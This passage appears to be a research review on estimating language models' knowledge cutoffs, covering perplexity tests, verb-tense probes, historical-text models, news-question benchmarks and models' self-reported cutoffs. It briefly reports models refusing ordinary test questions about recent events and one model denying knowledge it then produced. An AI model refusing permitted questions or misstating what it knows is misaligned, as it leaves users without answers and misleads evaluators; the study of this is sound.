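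Mentioning a reorganization could also prompt a model to guess that a province had merged with a neighbor. Three models that failed the test showed signs of this, naming the new province for 19 to 43% of the wards when the question mentioned the reorganization but for at most 8% when it gave only a date. The improvement with a date alone is therefore better evidence that a model knows about the reform.

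The old province may be a reasonable answer to a question about an old address, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names, without the abolished districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so they had probably taken the earlier question literally. But when a new ward name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time.

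Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate because so much older text describes it, but they didn't measure any model's training data. Some of their results fit this explanation. Models knew the new provinces, which presumably received most of the coverage, far better than the new wards. GPT-6 named the new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into one with another name, but it named the new ward for only 40% of the renamed wards, even when the question mentioned the reorganization. Later models also used the new map more often. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest didn't know about the reform, and only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone, unprompted, for about half of the wards. Later models have probably seen more text from after the reform, but their developer may also have changed other parts of their training.

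Models don't always favor the answer found in older text. In a study of replaced officeholders by Hossain and colleagues (2026), cited by Phan and Nguyen, four open models preferred the older holder only 4 to 10% of the time in cases where they could still recall the newer one. A new president gets a lot of coverage immediately, while a merged rural ward may get hardly any.

Telling a model today's date doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt and turned off step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the wards. Putting an "as of" date in the question worked better. With reasoning turned on, seven of the eight models tested never gave only the old province. But the "as of" date also caused Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to start assigning some unchanged wards to neighboring provinces.

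Replaced facts can therefore make a model's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does. Plain questions about Vietnamese addresses would suggest that most of the 20 models had learned nothing after June 2025. An evaluator could avoid this error by asking about new events that contradict nothing older, or by adding a date to each question and checking the answers on facts that haven't changed.

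## Finding the cutoff from the probabilities a model gives to text

A model usually gives a passage higher probability if it trained on that passage or on many like it. Researchers can therefore look for a cutoff by comparing the probabilities a model gives to text from different dates. This can reveal more than asking the model questions, which tests only what it can produce on request.

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

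perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it chose among four equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means a better prediction.

### Dated versions of the same article

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to date the Wikipedia text in a model's training data. They took monthly versions of 5,000 articles and measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. They dropped the most extreme 5% of each month's scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Every month has the same articles, so differences in topic can't explain the result.

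The paper also measured perplexity on 500 New York Times articles per month from January 2016 to July 2020. Each month has different articles, and the sign of a cutoff is a rise in perplexity on articles the model can't have seen. For models trained on the Pile, the rise came in early 2020, the date of the Pile's last web crawl.

The Pile models' perplexity on Wikipedia had a sharp minimum in March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For other models, the minimum came long before their training data ended. Falcon-RW's web data run to early 2023, but its perplexity was lowest around January 2020. That perplexity was low from late 2019 to early 2021, so the exact month means little. Model size did not change where the minimum fell, and 100 articles per month were enough to find it, while 50 gave less consistent results.

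Right truncation probably contributes to these early dates, along with the old copies and missed duplicates in the crawls. By early 2023, other websites had had more than three years to copy an article's 2019 version but only weeks to copy its January 2023 version. Copies of a version accumulate over time, as documents about an event do, so the newest versions should have the fewest copies.

### Verb tense as a clock

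van Adrichem and colleagues tried a simpler method, which needs no collection of dated documents. They gave a model the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of the verbs that could come next. After "In 1960 there", a model should favor "was" or "were". After a year that was still in the future for most of its training text, it should favor "is", "are" or "will". The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. A second version of the prompt adds a month.

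The table compares both versions with the perplexity method for 13 base models (models before post-training). The perplexity dates for the first eight models, from Pythia to RedPajama, come from Cheng and colleagues. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the method for the other five.

| Model | Data end used | Lowest perplexity | Tense, by year | Tense, by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B and 1.4B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
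| Pythia-6.9B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | Jul 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J-6B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | Jan 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | Jun 2023 | Jun 2019 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Dec 2023 | Oct 2018 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2018 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
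| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | Nov 2020 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |

The average error is 0.85 years for the yearly tense probe and 0.75 years for the monthly one, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. This comparison is partly unfair to perplexity, which estimates a cutoff for Wikipedia rather than for the whole corpus. For the Pile models, the table lists perplexity's estimate of March 2020 as six months early, although it matches the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy.

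Other wordings of the prompt gave similar results, including sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019". Prompts that tested facts worked much worse. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models to complete sentences about 18 recurring events and offices, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct when their training data ended only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Years of text about earlier host cities can outweigh the text about a new one, whereas a model can learn which tense goes with a year from almost any sentence about that year.

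### Does the tense probe show truncation?

Truncation should make the tense probe's estimates too early, because people write most of the past-tense text about a year after that year ends. Suppose people write 100 sentences about each year in the present or future tense, all by the end of that year, and then 60 in the past tense in each later year. A corpus that ends in December 2023 has no past-tense sentences about 2023, 60 about 2022 and 120 about 2021. The first year with more present- and future-tense sentences than past-tense ones is 2022, so the estimate is one year too early. With 40 past-tense sentences a year, the estimate would be 2021, and with 120 it would be 2023, the correct year.

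The estimated cutoff year was early for eight of the 13 models, exact for four and late for one, which fits this argument. If early and late errors were equally likely, at least eight of the nine errors would be early only about 2% of the time. But the models are not independent, because five were trained on the Pile, and the three Llama models probably share much of their data. The table covers only about six collections of text. The estimates were early for the models trained on four of them, early or exact for the Pile models, and exact or late for the OLMo 2 models.

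Whole years are also a coarse unit for an effect that may last only a few months. OLMo-7B's estimate of 2022 counts as twelve months early, although its data ended two or three months into 2023. An estimate of 2020 for a Pile model counts as exact whether the change of tense came in January or December. If a model's data ended in December 2023, an estimate of 2024 is nearly as accurate as one of 2023.

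With monthly prompts, the estimates are still early for eight models, but they are late for five. The typical error is about four months, though the estimate for OLMo 2 7B is five years after its data ends. Without that model, the estimates are about three months early on average. Yearly and monthly prompts can also give different dates for the same model, as with GPT-J, whose estimate is 2019 by year and November 2020 by month. So the table is weak evidence that estimates come out early, and it can't show whether the typical bias is three months or a year.

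Part of the apparent error may come from the dates used for the end of the training data. For RedPajama, van Adrichem and colleagues use June 2023, but Cheng and colleagues date its last crawl to January 2023, which would make the monthly estimate exact. For OLMo-7B, Cheng and colleagues give the later date, putting its last crawl in June 2023, three or four months after the date in the table.

### Comparison with the training text

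OLMo 2's public training data make it possible to check what the tense probe responds to. The table compares van Adrichem and colleagues' estimates for the models after each stage of pretraining with the verb counts already described:

| First year with more present and future than past | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
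| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models followed the text, with both estimates rising by two years in stage 2. Checks during the 1B model's training showed that its estimate was stable within each stage, and it persisted through post-training. The probe therefore seems to measure the balance of tenses in a model's training text, weighted heavily toward the last stage of pretraining. A developer could move the estimate by changing that stage's mix of text, without adding any newer documents.

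The stage 1 estimates are one or two years before the reported data end of December 2023, which fits truncation. But some of the text in that stage ended earlier than the reported date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched the stage 1 corpus for distinctive 14-word passages from statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee. It found passages from 68% of the documents released through 2021 but from none released in 2023 or later. The newest document with a match was a statement of November 2, 2022. If much of the other text also stopped around then, 2022 would be the right answer for stage 1. This is only a possibility, because the search covered one kind of text.

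### Models with a cutoff set by design

A stricter test uses models whose developers set the cutoff by selecting only old texts. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English published from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probabilities it gave to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run to 2025.

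Models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Luo and colleagues instead used bits per byte. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the three tokens in the earlier example take 1, 2 and 3 bits. If the text they form is 12 bytes long, it has 6/12 = 0.5 bits per byte.

TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, an increase of 30%. Historical models with other cutoffs showed similar increases, with surprise starting to rise gradually near each model's cutoff. The curve of a modern Llama model stayed fairly flat over the three centuries, so the later events are not simply harder for every model to predict.

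The increase still doesn't measure missing knowledge alone, because the event descriptions are in modern English, which is unfamiliar to a model trained on old books. Luo and colleagues showed the effect of style in another experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing. They had a language model rewrite 2,048 of the questions in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Removing questions on modern topics had made almost no difference to either model's accuracy.

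*How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) shows the same effect directly, reporting that a modern model's perplexity on 17th-century Italian text was 2.42 times its perplexity on a modernized version with the same meaning.

### A twenty-year gap in the Chinese court records

Liu (2026) controlled for more of these differences in *Lüshi-1840*. Lüshi-1840 is a model of classical Chinese trained on 12,262 books selected as pre-1840 works. Liu tested it on the official annals of the Qing dynasty, which historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911, so a single work covers both sides of the cutoff. Liu divided the model's surprise per character by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same passages. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. The same comparison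 showed a change of 1% or less for four modern models.

But the ratio started to rise decades before 1840. It was 0.88 for the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s and 1.20 for the 1840s. It rose early because of a long mention delay. Much of the model's text about the Qing dynasty comes from court chronicles, and court historians compiled the chronicle for 1821 to 1850 in 1856. A corpus that ends in 1840 can't include it, so coverage of court events thins out about twenty years before the data end. The amount of shared text also falls before 1840. For events up to 1820, 17% of the six-character sequences in the annals also occur in a training corpus built from the same books, but for the 1830s only 10% do.

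To find out how much of the rise came from the missing records, Liu trained two smaller models. The first used the same books as Lüshi-1840, and the second also used the later court records and 113 later books, which added 2.7% to the text. The two models' surprise differed by no more than 2% in any decade through the 1810s. In the 1820s, when the added records begin, the first model's surprise was 7% higher than the second's, and from the 1840s on it was 10 to 20% higher.

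Adding the records reduced the increase across the cutoff from 33% to 16%. The added coverage of the late period was still thinner than that of earlier years, which could explain the remaining increase. The modern reference model may also know late Qing events especially well. Liu couldn't separate these explanations.

A third small model was trained without books from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. For events after 1840, its surprise was 17% higher than that of the model trained on books up to 1840, although neither had records of those years. This is probably because the training data of the model with books up to 1840 included official Qing prose. The third model's surprise also jumped at 1644, but because the test material changed, not because the test had found the model's cutoff. Liu's material switches at 1644 from a history of the previous dynasty to the Qing annals, and the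 third model's surprise was already high on the few passages in the annals about earlier years.

### Separating time from style

Liu's results suggest two controls. The first is to take the test text from one work or one kind of source on both sides of the suspected cutoff. The second is to compare the model with another that differs only in having been trained on the later text. A modern reference model is a weaker substitute because it also differs in size, style and overall quality.

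*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses a design that doesn't need a closely matched model. Kocur trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared their surprisal on 14 terms from that period with their surprisal on 14 later terms. Each term appeared in a sentence written in the style of the period. The largest model's surprisal was 0.89 bits per byte on the older terms and 3.95 on the later ones. For Bielik, a modern Polish model, the figures were 1.39 and 1.26. The historical model was better on the older terms and far worse on the later ones, which a general difference in quality can't explain. Kocur had used some of the later terms to remove modern documents from the corpus, which could have exaggerated the gap. But 14 other later terms not used in the filtering, including the Polish words for penicillin and helicopter, gave almost the same result.

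Without such controls, a model can even give higher probabilities to documents from after its cutoff than to earlier ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested models from a family with known cutoffs, one at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. They compared pairs of Federal Reserve documents, one from before the model's cutoff and one from after. The earlier document had the higher average probability in only 16 to 49% of pairs, depending on the model, because the Federal Reserve's language has changed over the decades. A common score for detecting training text also failed. For OLMo 2, it distinguished statements from minutes well, but among documents of the same type and year, it couldn't reliably separate those found in the corpus from those not found.

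Style changes much less over the last few months before a modern cutoff than over a century. The effect of the cutoff is smaller too, so a modest shift in the mix of topics or sources could still hide it or be mistaken for it. Comparing versions of the same Wikipedia article avoids most of this problem, but the result depends on which versions websites copied most often.

Small amounts of late text can also go unnoticed. TypewriterLM generated the correct statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of volumes that their filter had dated to 1882, the year the series began. Liu's corpus still contained a few prefaces and notes from after 1840, including one from 1921, and none of the tests detected them. Probability tests therefore estimate an effective cutoff, the date after which a kind of text becomes scarce in the training data, and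 give little information about the date of the newest document.

Outsiders can't run these tests on most commercial models. The perplexity method requires the probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies, and developers of closed models rarely provide those probabilities. The tense probe needs only a few verb probabilities, which a researcher could approximate by sampling many continuations, but most commercial models are available only as assistants that answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Outsiders also can't run the strongest control, because only the developer could train a second version of the model with a few more months of text.

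## Finding the cutoff by asking about dated events

Outsiders can estimate a commercial model's cutoff by writing questions that each became answerable only after a particular date. They sort the questions by that date, score the model's answers and find where the scores fall. That point is the model's effective cutoff for the kind of event in the questions.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built such a test from the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those about the same story. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the team kept 1,713, or about seven for each week covered. They rejected questions that a model could answer without recent news, such as one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. A typical accepted question asks who was shot dead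 outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

The instructions tell each model to answer briefly or say that it doesn't know. Another language model compares the answer with a reference and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those given by two people.

### Locating the fall

Pęzik and colleagues find the fall with PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that divides a sequence of scores into segments with different averages. The boundaries between segments are called changepoints. In its usual form, PELT looks for the division with the lowest value of

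cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's average + β × number of changepoints

The penalty β stops PELT from adding changepoints that barely improve the fit. Suppose the scores are 1.6, 1.4, 1.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0. With a single average of 0.8, the squared distances add up to 4.0. A changepoint in the middle gives averages of 1.5 and 0.1 and reduces the sum to 0.08. A second changepoint would reduce it by less than 0.02, so with β = 1, PELT reports only one. PELT is called "pruned" because it drops positions that can't belong to the best division, which keeps it fast on long sequences.

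For xAI's Grok-4, PELT found one late fall from an average of 1.67, with changepoints close together on November 18, 2024 and January 1, 2025. xAI reports a cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, although Anthropic says its training data ran to March 2025. The average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff the paper lists.

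### A step or a gradual decline

A newer online edition by Pęzik and colleagues adds later models and gives average scores by month. The table shows ten months for each of four models, starting in a month when that model's score was still high.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported data end | Dec 2023 | Sep 2024 | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 |
| First month shown | Jan 2023 | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 |
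| Score in month 1 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Month 2 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| Month 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Month 4 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Month 5 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Month 6 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Month 7 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 8 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Month 9 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Month 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Each monthly average comes from about 30 questions, so chance can move it by 0.1 or 0.2. Even so, only Gemini 3 Pro's scores appear to drop suddenly. The other three models' scores decline over five months or more. Opus 4.5 scored 0.14 for May 2025, although Anthropic describes its knowledge as reliable up to that month.

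PELT can only represent a gradual decline as a series of flat steps. For scores of 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, it would report two changepoints with β = 0.3 and one with β = 0.5. Two changepoints therefore don't imply that two separate things happened.

How well a curve fits GPT-5's monthly scores for 2024 depends heavily on its shape. A single step from 1.76 (GPT-5's average for 2021 to 2023) to 0.07 (its average for 2025) fits badly, with a typical error of 0.40. A straight-line decline from mid-May to mid-November has a typical error of 0.14, about what chance would produce. The delay model has a typical error of 0.25, using the invented numbers from earlier (1,000 eventual documents, an average delay of 12 months and 50% recall at 200 documents) and training data that ends on September 30. It predicts lower scores for the spring than GPT-5 achieved, and no knowledge of October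 and November.

In the delay model, scores fall slowly at first and fastest just before the data end. Llama 3.3's scores instead fell by more than half between January and March 2023, then declined gradually until September. This looks more like a main source of text that ended early, followed by a smaller amount of later text. But a steeper recall curve would also produce a long tail, so the shape alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

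*FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, first checks that accuracy really fell, using a statistical test that allows for the many possible dates of the fall. It then fits a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to accuracy over time, and reports the first month of the low plateau as the boundary.

An analyst can put intervals around such dates by resampling. This means drawing a new set of questions at random from each month's questions, with repeats allowed, and fitting the three lines again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives one interval for the start of the decline and another for its end. The analyst should draw questions about the same event together, since a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. The intervals account only for chance in which questions the tester chose, so they will be too narrow if the three lines don't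 match the decline's real shape.

Some statistical methods also put an interval around a changepoint found by another algorithm, without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. In a simulation in *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), with 200 observations and a change at the 80th, an estimate of 79 produced an interval close to the true position. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) guarantees that its intervals contain the true changepoint with a chosen probability, but only if there is a single abrupt change, so its method might suit Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.

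### Refusals and hard questions

In LLMLagBench, a refusal usually scores zero, like a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those between its two changepoints and 95% of those after the second. Its score could therefore have dropped at the first changepoint because it knew less about 2023 or because it was less willing to answer.

A model's willingness to answer can greatly affect its score. Nvidia gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further post-training and released the result as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. For January 2023, the two models' scores were fairly close, at 1.66 for Meta's version and 1.37 for Nvidia's. For March 2023, they were 0.93 and 0.18. Truncation can't explain the difference, since the models share their pretraining data. The most likely cause is that Nvidia's version declined more questions about recent events.

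The wording of the system prompt can cause refusals. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some stated dates and cutoffs led small Llama models to refuse ordinary test questions, which the scoring counted as wrong. It recommends publishing refusal rates alongside accuracy. Multiple-choice questions avoid most refusals, but a model can guess the answers. Forcing a choice can also reveal more knowledge. GPT-5, for example, picked the right value for 61% of the financial facts it said it didn't know.

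Some months have harder questions. Llama 3.3 scored 1.54 for July 2021, 1.07 for August and 1.39 for September, and Sonnet 4 scored 1.34, 0.79 and 1.39 for the same months, though neither model's training data ended near August 2021.

A tester can separate difficulty from missing knowledge by giving the same questions to models with different cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from forecasting tournaments. The models gave a probability for each question, and the score was its squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a listed cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did no better than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its earlier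 advantage probably came from knowing outcomes. However, DeepSeek's cutoff is uncertain, and a test of financial facts puts the end of its knowledge before that quarter.

### Truncation or separate training stages

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's two falls might mark separate training stages, with initial pretraining on data up to early 2023 and smaller updates after that. The newer edition weakens this explanation, because 17 of its 44 models have their first fall in the same month, February 2023. Those 17 models come from at least ten developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage at the same time.

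Truncation doesn't explain the shared date either. It should make each model's decline start a similar length of time before its data ends, but the models with a first fall in February 2023 include GPT-4o mini, whose last fall was in September 2023, and Kimi K2, whose last fall was in January 2025. More likely, the questions about later events are somewhat harder, or a source that many developers use has less text about those events. Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro show no lasting fall in 2023, so the questions are answerable, but these models may know about less widely reported events that weaker models miss.

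Sonnet 4's scores for 2024 are better evidence of uneven training data. They were 0.54 for April and 1.21 for November, and had fallen to zero by February 2025. Truncation can't make a model score higher on newer events than on older ones of the same kind. The April questions weren't unusually hard, since Grok-4 scored 1.57 on them and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.89. Refusals could still explain the low April score, because Sonnet 4 gives April 2024 as its own cutoff.

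Better-designed questions could distinguish between these explanations. Under truncation, the decline should come later for heavily covered events than for obscure ones, and later for sports results, which newspapers print the same day, than for subjects that people write about slowly. If a large source of text stopped, the decline should come at nearly the same time even for events with very different delays in coverage. Testers could also ask for the date of a plane crash and the cause that investigators established a year later. A model whose data end between the two should get only the date right.

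Another check is to ask the developer's next model the same questions. If its training data ends six months later but the collection and training are otherwise similar, a decline caused by truncation should shift as a whole to six months later. A decline that stays at the same calendar date suggests that the questions or a data source shared by both models caused it.

### Tests with financial facts and dated quizzes

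*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. For the numerical facts, a model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough idea of the level isn't enough to pick the right one.

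The researchers limited how much a model could gain by guessing. They excluded from the knowledge score the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Because the Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of months, the researchers averaged accuracy over the three possible outcomes (raised, lowered and unchanged), weighted equally. A guesser would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

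The boundary depends on a threshold halfway between chance and the model's own past performance:

threshold = C + ½(B − C)

Here C is the chance score of 0.27 and B is the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. With B = 0.67, the threshold would be 0.47. A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. By this rule, knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the first quarter of 2023 for GPT-4o, and the second quarter of 2021 for Llama 3.3 70B.

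The rule works only if the model knows the older facts. Qian and colleagues also tested eleven small models trained on text up to fixed years between 2014 and 2022. These models scored between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, so the test couldn't locate the cutoffs. Luo and colleagues make the same point about models trained on historical text. If such a model can't recall earlier events, its failure to recall later ones means little.

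*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses a much lower threshold. For each month from 2005 to mid-2026, it gives a model only the date and asks it to recall which way the market moved. It repeats the question 20 times and counts how often the model gives a remembered outcome. It takes the cutoff to be the last month for which this rate exceeds 10%. The method excludes models whose answers about older months are no better than chance. This removed three small Llama models that still gave supposedly remembered outcomes for months long after their cutoffs.

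The cutoffs of the twelve remaining models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers gave a cutoff date for seven of these models. Five of the measured cutoffs were three to eight months earlier than the developer's date, one matched it, and one was a month later. Varying the threshold between 5% and 20% changed nine of the twelve cutoffs by at most a month, but moved Kimi-K2.6's by nine months.

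In an August blog post, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave more recent models eight-option quizzes, based on Wikipedia, about what happened on particular days. Error rates rose smoothly as the dates got later, which Shankar attributes to thin training data about recent events and to the models' ability to guess events shortly after their cutoff. Shankar therefore takes the midpoint of the rise as the cutoff.

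For GPT-5.4, the midpoint agreed with OpenAI's published cutoff. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5's training data and reliable knowledge both extend to May 2026, but the model showed no more knowledge than Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff. Questions about programming package versions gave the same result. If this is right, a model's knowledge can weaken before its training data ends, even when the developer's documentation gives the same date for the training data and reliable knowledge.

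### Llama 3.3 70B

The tests disagree most about Llama 3.3 70B:

| Source of the date | Material | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Financial facts | Halfway between past accuracy and chance | Q2 2021 |
| Pęzik and colleagues | News | First changepoint | Feb 2023 |
| Pęzik and colleagues | News | Last changepoint | Sep 2023 |
| Meta | Training data | Published by the developer | Dec 2023 |

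Pęzik and colleagues give October 2023 as the likely cutoff, and the model's score is zero from that month on. Judging by the financial facts, its knowledge ends more than two years earlier.

Part of the gap comes from what the questions ask about. The news questions cover stories that several outlets reported, and many ask for a name or an event that other articles would repeat. Few articles mention the average yen exchange rate for a given month, and a model that remembers the rate only roughly will choose the wrong option.

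A change in the mix of questions may also have lowered the score in 2021. From January 2021 on, Qian and colleagues included more statistics and share prices per month but still only one Fed decision, so Fed decisions make up 38% of the scored facts up to mid-2021 and 10% of those after it. Llama seems to have known Fed decisions much better than the other facts. It answered 32% of the questions about economic statistics correctly, and even GPT-4o answered only 33% of those about share prices correctly, so Llama's overall score of 43% implies about 75% on Fed decisions. If its accuracy on each kind of fact had stayed the same, the new mix would have lowered its score from about 48% to 36%, just under the threshold of about 38%.

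This calculation assumes that the score pools all the facts, as its chance level of 27% suggests. The calculation probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because Qian and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Separate results for each kind of fact would show how much knowledge Llama actually lost.

Truncation could explain the rest only if text about these facts accumulates very slowly. On the recall curve used earlier, recall falls below half its plateau only for events with less than half of their text written when the data ends. A boundary 30 months before the data end would therefore require most of the text about a month's figures to appear more than 30 months later. That seems unlikely for share prices, which newspapers and websites publish the same day. Such a delay is more plausible if the model learned the figures mainly from historical tables,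 and its training data contained old copies of them.

Jia's test dates the closely related Llama 3.1 70B to December 2023, the same cutoff Meta gives. But the test counts how often the model offers an outcome, correct or not, and the direction the model remembered was right for only 68% of the earlier months, when guessing would give about 50%. Llama 3.1 also gives December 2023 when asked for its cutoff, so the match may show the date after which it learned to stop answering rather than the date its knowledge ends.

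### The last reliable date and the last trace

A model's last reliable date is the latest date for which it does about as well as on older events. Its last trace is the latest date about which it shows any knowledge. For GPT-5, the fitted line puts the last reliable date in May 2024 and the last trace in November. The midpoint rules of Qian and colleagues and of Shankar give a date between these two, while Jia's 10% rule and the start of *FinCutBench*'s low plateau come close to the last trace.

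Someone who wants facts from a model needs the last date for which its knowledge is reliable. Researchers who test models by having them forecast past events need the last date for which the model shows any knowledge, because a model that already knows some outcomes will seem better at forecasting than it is. Qian and colleagues recommend testing only on periods after the measured boundary, with a margin for uncertainty. The boundary they measured for GPT-5 is the end of September 2024. Without a margin, a test would include the next two months, but GPT-5 still scored 0.36 on news from October and 0.29 on news from November.

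The boundary also has to fit the task. A test of Llama 3.3's stock forecasts that started in July 2021, after its financial boundary, would cover a period whose news it can recall well. Llama 3.3 averaged 1.38 points out of 2 on the events of 2022, and recalling a company's troubles can help it predict the share price even if it has never memorized the price.

A model may have information about events after the cutoff date its developer states. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing anything from November 2023 onward. When the system prompt gave that month as its cutoff, the model produced information about a November 15 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which news outlets had first reported on November 8. The paper notes that users' ratings of answers, collected after pretraining, can also give a model a little information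 about later events. Anthropic acknowledged such traces in an early statement, quoted by Willison, which said that Claude's data ended in December 2022 but that it "may know some events into early 2023".

The last trace of a model's knowledge is hard to date because this requires showing that the model knows nothing about later events. If a model knows 5% of a month's events, 30 questions will miss all of them about one time in five. A 95% chance of including at least one event it knows requires 59 questions. Models also score some points through lucky guesses or grading errors, which can make slight knowledge hard to detect. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.24 for events of 2024, after its only changepoint, and 0.11 for events of 2025, which its training data can't have covered. It probably knew a little about 2024, but this isn't clear from any single month's score.

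Telling the model to ignore what it knows only partly solves the problem. When Li and colleagues instructed models to use only knowledge from before 2023, the models' advantage on questions whose outcomes they could have learned in training fell by 48%.

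## What models say about their own cutoff and knowledge

Asking a model for its cutoff takes one question instead of the hundreds needed to measure it, but models often give the wrong date, usually one that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' dates and with the falls they had found in the models' scores on news questions. The table shows 18 of these models and gives the last fall for any model whose scores fell more than once.

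| Model | Developer's date | Last fall in news scores | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Apr 2022 | Sep 2021 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | Sep 2023 | Oct 2021 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2021 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | 2021 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Mar 2024 | Sep 2022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 |
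| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Jun 2024 | Jun 2024 | Sep 2021 or 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jun 2024 | Jul 2024 |
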